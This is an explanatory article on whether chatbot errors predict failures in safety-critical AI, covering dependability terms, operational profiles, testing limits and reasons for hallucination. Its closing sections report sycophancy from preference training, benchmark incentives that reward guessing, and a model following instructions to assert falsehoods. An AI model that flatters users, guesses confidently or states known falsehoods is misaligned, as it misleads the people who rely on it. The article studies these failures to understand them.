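# Do Chatbot Failures Predict Failures in Safety-Critical AI? Reliability, Assurance and the Transfer of Evidence

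## Chatbots, safety-critical systems and what it means for a failure to carry over

In the spring of 2026, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because an AI chatbot had misidentified its cargo, according to a CNN report that Schuler (2026) summarised in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*.

Most people encounter AI through chatbots and have seen them get things wrong. Some infer that AI in weapons, vehicles, aircraft and hospitals will get things wrong too. Others see years of good service in one of these fields and become confident in a new system elsewhere. Whether either inference holds depends on what the two systems have in common and on what exactly people expect to carry over. Safety engineers have fairly precise terms for most of this, which matter because people use "AI errors" to mean several different things.

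### What the systems take in and put out

A general-purpose chatbot is a conversational product built on a large language model and offered for almost any task. It takes in text, and often images or sound, and mostly produces text. The language model generates that text one fragment at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next fragment from everything in the conversation so far, the software picks one, and the process repeats. No step in this loop checks whether the text is true, although a developer can add one, such as a web search. False content that a model presents as fact is called hallucination.

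An AI model is different from the product built on it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Models like GPT-5 are also called foundation models because developers train them on broad data and then adapt them to many uses.

An object detector in a car or a weapon takes in a camera image, or the returns from a radar or laser scanner, and outputs a list of possible objects. Each entry gives a position (usually a box around part of the image), a label from a fixed set such as "pedestrian" or "truck", and a score for how strongly the input matches that label. The designers choose a threshold, and the rest of the system ignores anything that scores below it. Lowering the threshold makes the detector miss fewer objects but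 raise more false alarms.

A learned controller takes in measurements of a machine and its surroundings, such as speed, tilt or the distance to the car ahead, and outputs a command, such as a steering angle or throttle setting. It does this many times a second, and each command changes what the sensors measure next. Later commands may therefore correct a small error, or they may amplify it until the machine goes out of control. Vehicles and weapons often connect such parts in sequence. The detector sends its list to planning software, which sends a plan to a controller that may or may not be learned.

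### Failure, hazard and risk

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a standard source for the vocabulary of computer failures, defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. This can happen because the system doesn't meet its specification or because the specification doesn't describe the job properly. The definition fits a detector well enough but is harder to apply to a chatbot, because nobody can write a full specification for answering almost any question, and whether a vague or one-sided answer counts as a failure is often a matter of judgement.

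Avizienis and colleagues also distinguish a failure from the fault and the error that precede it. A fault is the cause, an error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure happens only when the error reaches outside the system. For example, a detector's training images might contain very few people in wheelchairs. This fault can lie dormant for years, until a wheelchair user crosses the road and the detector gives them a score below the threshold, which is an error. The error leads to a failure of the car if nothing else detects the person, but not if the laser scanner does and the car brakes.

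A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system fails, such as a missed detection, a false alarm or an invented fact. A failure profile describes how often the system fails, in which modes and under which conditions. For example, the detectors in two self-driving cars may each miss one pedestrian in a thousand, one more or less at random and the other almost always at dusk. They have the same failure rate but different failure profiles, which would matter to a city deciding when to let the cars drive.

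Engineers use a separate set of terms to describe harm. The definitions in *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's system-safety standard, are fairly typical. A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an unplanned event that causes death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. Severity is the size of the possible consequences. Risk combines the severity of a mishap with the probability that it will happen. Civilian engineering also distinguishes hazards from the risks they create, and IEEE's overview *Hazard* traces this distinction to the international guide ISO/IEC Guide 51.

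The standard sorts severity into four categories. In the 2012 edition a catastrophic mishap is one that could kill or permanently disable someone, or cost more than $10 million; a negligible one could cost an injured worker less than a day. Rodriguez (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference presentation on the definitions, shows how severity and probability combine into a level of risk:

| Probability of the mishap | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
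|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A negligible mishap that happens all the time gets the same rating, Medium, as a catastrophe so unlikely that one may assume it will never happen. The rows count only mishaps, not mistakes in general. A chatbot that gives the wrong year for a film ten thousand times a day does not appear in the table, because nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged.

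A safety-critical system is one whose failure can directly or indirectly injure or kill people. (The Department of Defense instead applies the term to anything whose mishaps would fall into its two worst categories, which include large financial losses.) Because the definition covers indirect harm, it includes decision-support systems, which inform or recommend while a person formally decides. A chatbot that is not safety-critical when it suggests recipes may well become so when an intelligence analyst asks it what a ship is carrying.

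### Reliability, safety and assurance

Avizienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. More of one often brings more of the other, but a system can have either without the other.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known recent case. Its flight-control software included MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitching up too steeply. On two flights, in 2018 and 2019, the sensor gave false readings. MCAS responded as designed and pushed the nose down repeatedly, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, call the crashes an egregious example of a typical pattern: the engineers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single sensor. By their account,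 no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements; the problem has always been in the requirements themselves. Conversely, a system can do its job badly without hurting anyone, as when a driverless shuttle stops abruptly for every plastic bag, though such stops do risk a rear-end collision.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude from cases like this that safety belongs to a system in a particular environment, because the hazards are in the environment. Most safety engineers would accept this principle. It is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers but does not certify software separately. It considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft.

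Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe or reliable for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the process for a system such as an autopilot. The engineers describe the environment, including the weather, the crew and the ways sensors can fail. They state what the autopilot must do, look for circumstances in which doing it could lead to harm, write safety requirements to address those hazards, and check that the requirements cover them. They specify how the autopilot will work only after these steps, then build it and verify that it meets the requirements. The argument and its evidence go into a safety case (the broader term is assurance case), which someone else can challenge before the aircraft enters service.

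The case has to support a judgement of how safe the system is, for example that a critical failure will occur less than once in a billion hours, and a judgement of how confident anyone should be in that figure. The two are easy to confuse. A new system might be extremely safe even though nobody can yet know it.

Machine learning makes the later steps hard because engineers seldom understand in detail how a trained model produces its outputs. Foundation models make the earlier steps difficult too, since their developers do not know the environment in which the model will be used. As Bloomfield and Rushby point out, this leaves much of the work to whoever builds the application.

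### What two systems can have in common

The term "AI" covers some systems that are nearly identical internally and others that are unrelated. Three relations between systems are worth distinguishing, and they depend on how developers built the systems.

Most current AI consists of neural networks, which Bengio and colleagues describe as layers of connected processing nodes. Each connection has a strength, or weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong, until the network performs well on its training examples. Because nobody writes the rules by hand, what a network can do and where it goes wrong depend heavily on the weights that training produced.

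Two systems run the same model when they contain the same trained network, perhaps with some extra training on top. Bengio and colleagues mention that a general-purpose model could be trained further on a large collection of radiological images. A hospital tool made this way and a chatbot made from the same original model would share the results of the first, much larger round of training.

Systems share only a method when their developers used the same technique but trained separate networks. The transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, has also greatly improved image and speech recognition. A chatbot and a speech recogniser on a flight deck could both be transformers yet share no weights or training examples.

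Some systems share only the name "AI" with chatbots. Before neural networks became dominant, much of AI consisted of rules that people wrote by hand, and plenty of such software is still in use. A program that warns a pharmacist about two clashing drugs by looking them up in a list compiled by experts may be marketed as AI, but it has no training data or learned weights.

The borders between these relations are somewhat blurred. In distillation, developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", so the student may imitate the teacher closely but has its own weights. The relation between two systems can also change as products change. Bloomfield and Rushby expected developers to start using frontier models, the most capable general ones, for narrow jobs that once needed a custom-built system. Bengio and colleagues already list robotics and navigation systems among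 the types of general-purpose AI. A robot and a chatbot that shared only a method a few years ago may now run on the same model.

### Four claims about carrying over

The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* opens by observing that all users of AI know it sometimes produces false results. This leaves open what users' experience is meant to tell us about the military's, and there are at least four possibilities.

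Carrying over could mean that the failure rate stays the same, so that if a chatbot gets one answer in ten wrong, an AI weapon will misfire one time in ten. But the rates have different denominators. Chatbot testers usually count wrong answers per question, while aviation engineers count failures per hour of flight. A car's object detector that processes 30 images a second processes 108,000 in an hour. If an object is in view the whole time and the detector misses it in one image in a hundred, it misses the object 1,080 times. The car may still never lose track of the object if the misses are scattered and the software follows objects from one image to the next. The failure rate also depends on the operational profile, which is the mix of inputs and situations the system encounters in use.

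A weaker claim is that the failure mode carries over, even if its frequency differs. For example, because chatbots invent facts, a detector might report objects that are not there. But a system's possible outputs limit how it can fail, so a controller that outputs only steering angles cannot fabricate a court case. Shared terms can also make two failure modes look more alike than they are, as when some authors use "hallucination" for both false sentences and false detections by sensors.

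The claim may instead concern the underlying cause. For example, both systems might do badly under distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. This claim can be true even when the other two are false. The same cause may produce an invented citation in a chatbot and a missed cyclist in a car, and it may produce no failures in the car as long as the roads look like the training images. The same failure mode can also have unrelated causes. For example, a detector may miss a cyclist because it had too little training data or because there is mud on the lens.

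The last claim is about assurance evidence, the tests, service records and arguments that justified confidence in one system. People usually make this claim about good results, as when a manufacturer says that a model has already proved reliable elsewhere. It concerns what anyone is entitled to believe about the new system, which is a separate question from how that system will behave. Evidence about software can fail to apply even when the identical software is used in a new system. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost within a minute of launch because its engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4, where it had worked well, and the new rocket's flight path produced values too large for the software to handle. Some evidence carries over more easily. Bloomfield and Rushby compare good coding practice and disciplined testing to the quality of the metal in a component, which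 engineers want to be high whatever the component is for. In their view, a good deal of what people write about assuring AI stays at this general level. They ask which general claims about a foundation model would most help someone who is building a particular application on it.

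## How a failure rate depends on what the system is used for

Developers often summarize a model by its failure rate on a test. That rate depends on the test inputs as well as the model, which limits its value to anyone who wants to reuse it for something they build with the model. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) says that people speak loosely of a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment. It notes that even operating systems are much more reliable at some sites than at others.

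### One model, three failure rates

To see why, sort the possible inputs into classes. Write tᵢ for the share of inputs that fall into class i, and qᵢ for the share of those on which the system fails. The overall probability of failure is then

P = t₁q₁ + t₂q₂ + … + tₙqₙ

*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) uses this sum to compare one system in two environments. The shares t₁ to tₙ describe the operational profile. John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, popularised operational profiles in the early 1990s and advised developers to estimate how often users would need each function and to test accordingly.

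Imagine an image model that identifies vehicles. It fails on 0.1% of routine images, on 5% of unusual ones (snow, odd angles, rare vehicles) and on 40% of hostile ones, in which someone has used camouflage or decoys to fool it. Three customers install it:

| Where it works | Routine images | Unusual images | Hostile images | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public roads | 95% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 0.38% |
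| War zone | 60% | 30% | 10% | 5.6% |
| Car park | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% | about 0.1% |

On public roads, routine images contribute 0.095 percentage points to the total failure rate, unusual images 0.245 and hostile images 0.04. With the same weights, the model fails about 15 times as often in the war zone as on public roads, and more than 50 times as often as in the car park.

The mix of failures also changes. Routine images account for about 95% of failures in the car park but only about 1% in the war zone, where hostile images account for 72%. Halving the failure rate on routine images would therefore nearly halve the failures in the car park but make almost no difference in the war zone.

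### Failures per question, per demand and per hour

Every row of the table counts failures per image, so the rows can be compared directly. Chatbot testers count errors per question, but elsewhere engineers choose the unit to suit the system. Littlewood and Strigini recommend failures per hour for a system that continuously controls something dangerous. A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system acts only when something else has gone wrong, so they would count its failures per demand. For flight-control electronics they suggest a rate per flight, because safety-related failures are most likely at take-off and landing, and an hourly average would hide this.

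Converting between failures per demand and failures per year requires knowing how often demands arise. Suppose a shutdown system fails on one demand in a thousand. If a reactor needs it once a decade, the system will fail about once in 10,000 years. If another plant needs the same system every hour, it will fail about once every six weeks.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), converted an aircraft's target failure rate per mission into a rate per input. The target was one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, and the software handled ten inputs a second. Each mission then contains 360,000 inputs, so the software may fail on no more than about 3 in every million billion inputs. The calculation assumes that each input carries the same small risk regardless of the one before, but real inputs arrive in runs, as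 when a camera in fog sends thousands of foggy images in a row.

What a record counts as a failure also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that checks a self-driving car's plans and either allows them or intervenes. They count each decision by the monitor as one demand, however many camera images went into it. In their made-up log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervenes needlessly twice and misses a danger twice. A coarser log would show only four failures, so a reader could not tell how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

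A detailed log takes a lot of work. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, someone has to reconstruct what the car would otherwise have done to determine whether braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad also restrict their log to narrow conditions, for example one software version at urban junctions with traffic lights, by day, in dry weather, at 10 to 15 metres per second. Without this detail, nobody can work out the separate qᵢ or adjust the record for a different mix of conditions.

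### How much testing the targets require

IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, sets four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Each level limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. The limit is per demand for functions that act at most about once a year, and per hour for those that act more often or continuously. The hourly limits are smaller by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year. A chatbot that answers 99% of questions correctly would be on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2 only if each question were a rare demand on a safety function and every wrong answer were dangerous.

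Civil aviation is stricter still, with a well-known limit of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain its origin in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole working life of all aircraft of a type. Together, those aircraft make 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which gives a limit of about one in a billion per hour. Littlewood and Strigini did not think this limit excessive. They calculated that a system that only just met it would still have about a one in ten chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

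How much testing would it take to show that a system meets such a target? Suppose it passes n tests in a row. If it fails each test with probability p, the chance of n passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the system fails less than one time in a hundred, because a worse system would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 300. The same reasoning works for hours of operation if the failure rate is constant. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, stress that 95% confidence in this sense is different from a 95% probability that the system is good enough, although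 people use both to make decisions.

Applying the rule to the least demanding end of each level gives the following amounts of failure-free evidence:

| Target | Dangerous failures per demand, below | Clean demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million (340 years) |
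| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million (34,000 years) |
| Civil aircraft | – | – | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion (340,000 years) |

Running many copies at once shortens the test, but a thousand aircraft would still have to fly day and night for 340 years. Some targets are clearly achievable, such as 3,000 demands on a system that testers can run in a laboratory.

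The tests must also resemble the intended use. In the car park, the vehicle model has about an even chance of getting 700 images in a row right. A tester who saw such a run would claim a failure rate below 0.43%. The claim would be true of the car park, but the model's failure rate in the war zone is 13 times that bound. Bloomfield and Rushby add that testers need an accurate operational profile, a properly random sample from it and a reliable way to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Using the system "randomly" does not meet these requirements.

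### Attempts to get around the limit

Butler and Finelli of NASA investigated whether better statistical methods could reduce the testing. They first estimated that testers would wait 1.14 million years to see one failure of a system that just met their aviation target, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once. They then tried reliability growth models, which use the failures found so far to predict how reliable a program will become as engineers remove its bugs. In one experimental program, the failure rate dropped from 98% of inputs to 0.08% between the first and the sixth bug removed. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

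Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive few inputs. If a system receives only one input a day in service and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure in testing falls to 16 months. They thought this would rarely help, because such systems usually take longer to process each input. The exception doesn't apply to flight controls, which receive ten or more inputs a second.

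Littlewood and Strigini reached similar conclusions by a different route. They showed that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for some number of hours without failure should give it an even chance of running for the same number again. Even odds of a billion hours without failure would therefore require having already seen a billion. Bloomfield and Rushby use this weaker standard when they estimate that aviation would need about 115,000 years of testing. Removing bugs also brings diminishing returns, because the ones that cause frequent failures turn up first. In one military command-and-control system, testing for nearly 12 times as long increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

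In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their earlier work and considered its basic message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but assessors had to worry more about whether the simulator was faithful and the automatic marking correct. They rejected two opposite reactions to their work. Some engineers wanted to stop using probabilities for software altogether, while others cited the impossibility of proving a failure rate of one in a billion as a reason to certify aircraft without proof. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a universal numerical limit, which they thought would be absurd because systems differ so much.

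*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this kind of reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. Fleets do have fatal crashes, and Kalra and Paddock estimated that a fleet would need about 5 billion miles to show a fatality rate 20% lower than that of humans. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a fleet with that lower rate would have about 43 fatalities over that distance. After 43 fatalities, their own, more cautious method requires about 79 billion miles to support the same claim. Kalra and Paddock concluded that some demonstrations would take hundreds of billions of miles, and that the fleets of the time would need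 tens or even hundreds of years. Robotaxi companies now cover such distances much faster, but the mileage required is the same.

### When a failure rate can move to a new use

If direct testing is too slow, it is tempting to borrow evidence from somewhere else. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, computer scientists who study causal inference, have worked out when this is legitimate for experiments, under the name of transportability. In one of their examples, researchers measure the effect of a treatment at each age in Los Angeles and want to predict its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If age captures every relevant difference between the cities, they can keep the effects by age and weight them by the ages of New Yorkers:

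P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z), summed over all ages z

Here y is the outcome, do(x) means the researchers set the treatment to x rather than observing it, and the star marks New York. For a deployed model, z is the class of input, x is the use of this model and y is a failure. The formula then becomes the sum for the vehicle model, with the old qᵢ and the new tᵢ.

This calculation assumes that, within each class, the system fails equally often in both places, but a broad class can hide differences. Suppose half of the unusual images on public roads show snow, on which the model fails 9% of the time, and half show rare vehicles, on which it fails 1% of the time. In a northern town where all the unusual images show snow, the overall failure rate rises from 0.38% to 0.58%, even though the shares of routine, unusual and hostile images are the same. The problem is worse for hostile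 inputs, because attackers look for whatever works and repeat it, so a 40% failure rate against last year's decoys may not hold for next year's.

Every class of input in the new use must also have come up in the old one. The owner of the car park has no hostile images, so they don't know that the model fails on 40% of them. Someone must also know the mix of classes in the new use, and Bloomfield and Rushby point out that developers of foundation models often don't. These developers could still publish failure rates by class and let each builder supply the mix, which would be much more useful than a single overall figure.

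Reweighting works best when two systems run the same model with the same settings, because there is then good reason to expect the qᵢ to stay the same. Extra training can change them. If two systems share only a method, reweighting the failure rates of one cannot give those of the other, since separately trained networks may differ on every class. A chatbot and a rule-based drug checker that share only the name "AI" may have no class of input in common.

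Assessors can sometimes compare failure rates in testing and in service without knowing the exact numbers. Salako and colleagues describe a test environment that deliberately contains more of the inputs on which the system fails most than it will meet in service. If the failure rate within each class of input stays the same, the overall rate must be lower in service than in the test. But it is hard to know which inputs are stressful. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that nobody could yet characterise the stress of a software system's environment well enough to relate one environment to another. Salako and colleagues accept that an assessor may be wrong about which inputs are stressful, and they attach a probability to this.

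### Evidence from a similar system as a prior

Bayesian inference lets an assessor use such partial knowledge. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with test results. Experience with a similar system can inform the prior. But hardly anyone can justify a complete distribution, and when the tests produce few or no failures, the details of the prior that the assessor made up can determine the answer.

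Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, used what later papers call conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some goal. The assessor then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement leads to the least favourable conclusion. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that this worst-case prior is a cautious reading of the evidence and need not be what the assessor believes.

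Zhao and colleagues apply the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem. Suppose engineers are 90% confident, before any road testing, that their car is 100 times safer than a human driver. In the worst case, the remaining 10% is the probability that the car is slightly worse than a human driver, so the odds in favour of the safe car are 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Over 69 million miles, the safe car has a 99% chance of no fatality and the other car a 47% chance. Driving that far without a fatality therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.1, which is just enough. The prior cuts the requirement from Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to 69 million. With only 10% prior confidence, the method requires 476 million miles.

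Now suppose the company wants to move the car to a second city after those 69 million clean miles. How much it must drive there depends on how sure the assessor is that the car will be no less safe in the new city:

| Confidence that the second city is no worse | Further fatality-free miles needed there |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

A doubt of one in a hundred means 19 million miles of driving. At 80% confidence, the company needs more miles in the second city than in the first. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this looks paradoxical. It happens because the assessor had a strong prior about the car in the first city, but has only the comparison between the two cities to go on for the second.

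Driving more miles in the first city helps only up to a point. A spotless record there is consistent with the car being safe everywhere, but also with the first city being exceptionally easy and the second not. Beyond that point, the cautious assessor gives more and more weight to the second explanation as the miles accumulate. Salako and colleagues found the same pattern under several other ways of stating the belief that the new use is no worse. None of these beliefs rules out a system that is extremely reliable in one place and poor in another.

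Replacing the system raises a similar problem. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, consider an old system known to fail on one demand in 1,000 and an assessor who is 90% confident that its replacement is no worse. In the worst case, the replacement fails on every demand if the assessor is wrong, so its expected failure probability is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1, or about one in ten. At 99% confidence it is still about one in 90, more than ten times the old system's rate.

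A little direct testing removes much of this pessimism. In a related example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, and again 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Ten successful tests of the new system reduce its worst-case probability of failure from about 11% to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to about 0.1%. More tests don't reduce it further, because the assessor has given no reason to expect better than the old system's bound.

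Littlewood and colleagues show that taking the whole distribution for the old system as the prior for the new one is too optimistic, even when the new system is certainly no worse. The improvement may have turned a terrible system into a mediocre one, which passes many tests that the terrible one would have failed.

A prior could instead rest on a development method's general record. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method that has produced n successful products out of n. If nothing else is known about the method, the probability that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, leaving about an 8% chance of failure. The calculation also assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity for software. They asked whether, and how closely, building an automatic landing system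 resembles building electronic flight controls. A good record for neural networks in general would be much weaker evidence than one team's record of building similar products.

Aircraft software can be trusted beyond what testing alone would support because its makers start with strong confidence from examining the design. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if assessors are 95% confident that the software contains no faults, conservative Bayesian inference allows them to expect about ten further failure-free hours for every failure-free hour of testing. Ten thousand hours of tests can then cover the first 100,000 hours of service, while few aircraft are flying, and that service supports the next period. Early passengers do face a higher estimated risk than later ones, an objection that Bloomfield and Rushby credit to the safety engineer Philip Koopman, but they consider this acceptable as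 long as the risk is tolerable from the start. The 95% confidence is harder to justify for neural networks. Bloomfield and Rushby think that the necessary understanding of the design is currently infeasible for machine learning, and they would rather put their confidence in simpler software that checks what the network does.

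## How task and training shape the errors a system makes

The kinds of input on which a neural network fails most often depend largely on how its developers trained it. A chatbot's language model, an object detector and a learned controller may all be neural networks, but developers train them on different tasks and score them in different ways, so they tend to make different kinds of errors.

### Why language models invent facts

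Developers first train a language model to predict text. For each token (a word or part of a word), the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is close to zero when the model confidently predicts the correct token, and it grows without limit as the probability given to that token approaches zero. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions found in the training text.

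When a sentence in the training text gives an obscure person's name and then "was born on", a date nearly always comes next. A model with no information about the person scores best by spreading its probability over the whole year. The software then picks one day, so the reader sees a precise date that is almost certainly wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

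They explain such errors by comparing writing with an easier job, sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones. Imagine a pile that is half valid statements and half random plausible errors. The model sorts the pile by accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × (rate of errors in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

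|V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous responses. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and only two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so this term is tiny. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is how far the model's share of high-probability statements differs from their share in the training text. Prediction training keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its score just by rescaling its probabilities. If the model can only guess at random when sorting right birthdays from wrong ones, it is wrong half the time, and the formula implies that nearly all the birthdays it writes will be wrong.

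A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the share of facts in this position. If a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one seen of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has had only prediction training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With a billion training examples, the corrections to this figure come to about one percentage point plus δ. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already derived a similar lower bound, but did not allow for questions or for answers like "I don't know".

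The result applies to arbitrary facts, which a model can't infer from a pattern. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears so often in training text. Other errors have other causes. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because it receives text as tokens rather than letters. A related model that spelled the word out before answering got it right. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text, and they can make errors on questions unlike those in their training data, a problem known as distribution shift.

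The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates. The theorem does not apply to it because it is badly calibrated as a model of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can abstain. Whether it does so depends on the later stages of training.

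### Rewards for guessing and for agreeing

Developers next train the model on scored tasks and compare versions using public tests. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know" when uncertain.

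"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 60% sure should then abstain, because answering would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, compared with zero for abstaining.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which develops the same theory, includes an experiment in which four models from late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answered 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, then checked whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the software recorded an abstention. The published scores imply that this check cut wrong answers from between 28% and 47% of all questions to between 9% and 20%. Correct answers also fell, by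 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected the change. When the questions included the scoring rule, a version of the check improved every model's score, even with no penalty for errors. Without the check, all four models scored below zero when the stated penalty for an error was three or nine points, which is worse than if they had answered nothing.

This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage developers from adopting a useful fix. It is weaker evidence that the scores caused the models to guess, because the experiment did not compare models trained under each scoring rule. The formal argument still makes a causal link plausible.

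Training on human preferences can produce a different error, sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Raters choose the better of two answers, and developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will like. They then train the chatbot's model to score well with the reward model. People usually prefer better answers, but they also like agreement and praise. If raters prefer an encouraging review of a bad business plan to an accurate one even slightly more than half the time, training will push the model towards encouragement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

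A sycophantic model may answer a question correctly, then switch to a wrong answer when the user hints at it. A test that asks only neutral questions will miss this error, even if the questions cover obscure facts.

Developers can reduce sycophancy. In June 2026 Anthropic reported markedly less sycophancy and hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6. It qualified this with a remark about "wet blanket" responses, a label that suggests some overcorrection. But progress is not steady. Anthropic found that when the harm seemed low, a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, more often followed developers' instructions to assert things it had the information to recognise as false.

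### Hallucination rates in late 2026

The best current figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Because the test measures recall, the models presumably answer without searching the web, though Artificial Analysis does not list search settings with its results. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so refusals do not lower it.

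Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 at its highest effort setting. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it must get about 12% wrong and decline or only partly answer the other 9%. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly. Fable 5.2's rate is more than 50%, while Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest, 4%.

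These two percentages have different denominators. A 4% hallucination rate means the Gemini models give wrong answers to fewer than 4% of all the questions. Their net scores are below Fable's, which implies that they get at most about two thirds right and decline most of the rest. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that presumably declines nearly everything, has the third-lowest hallucination rate.

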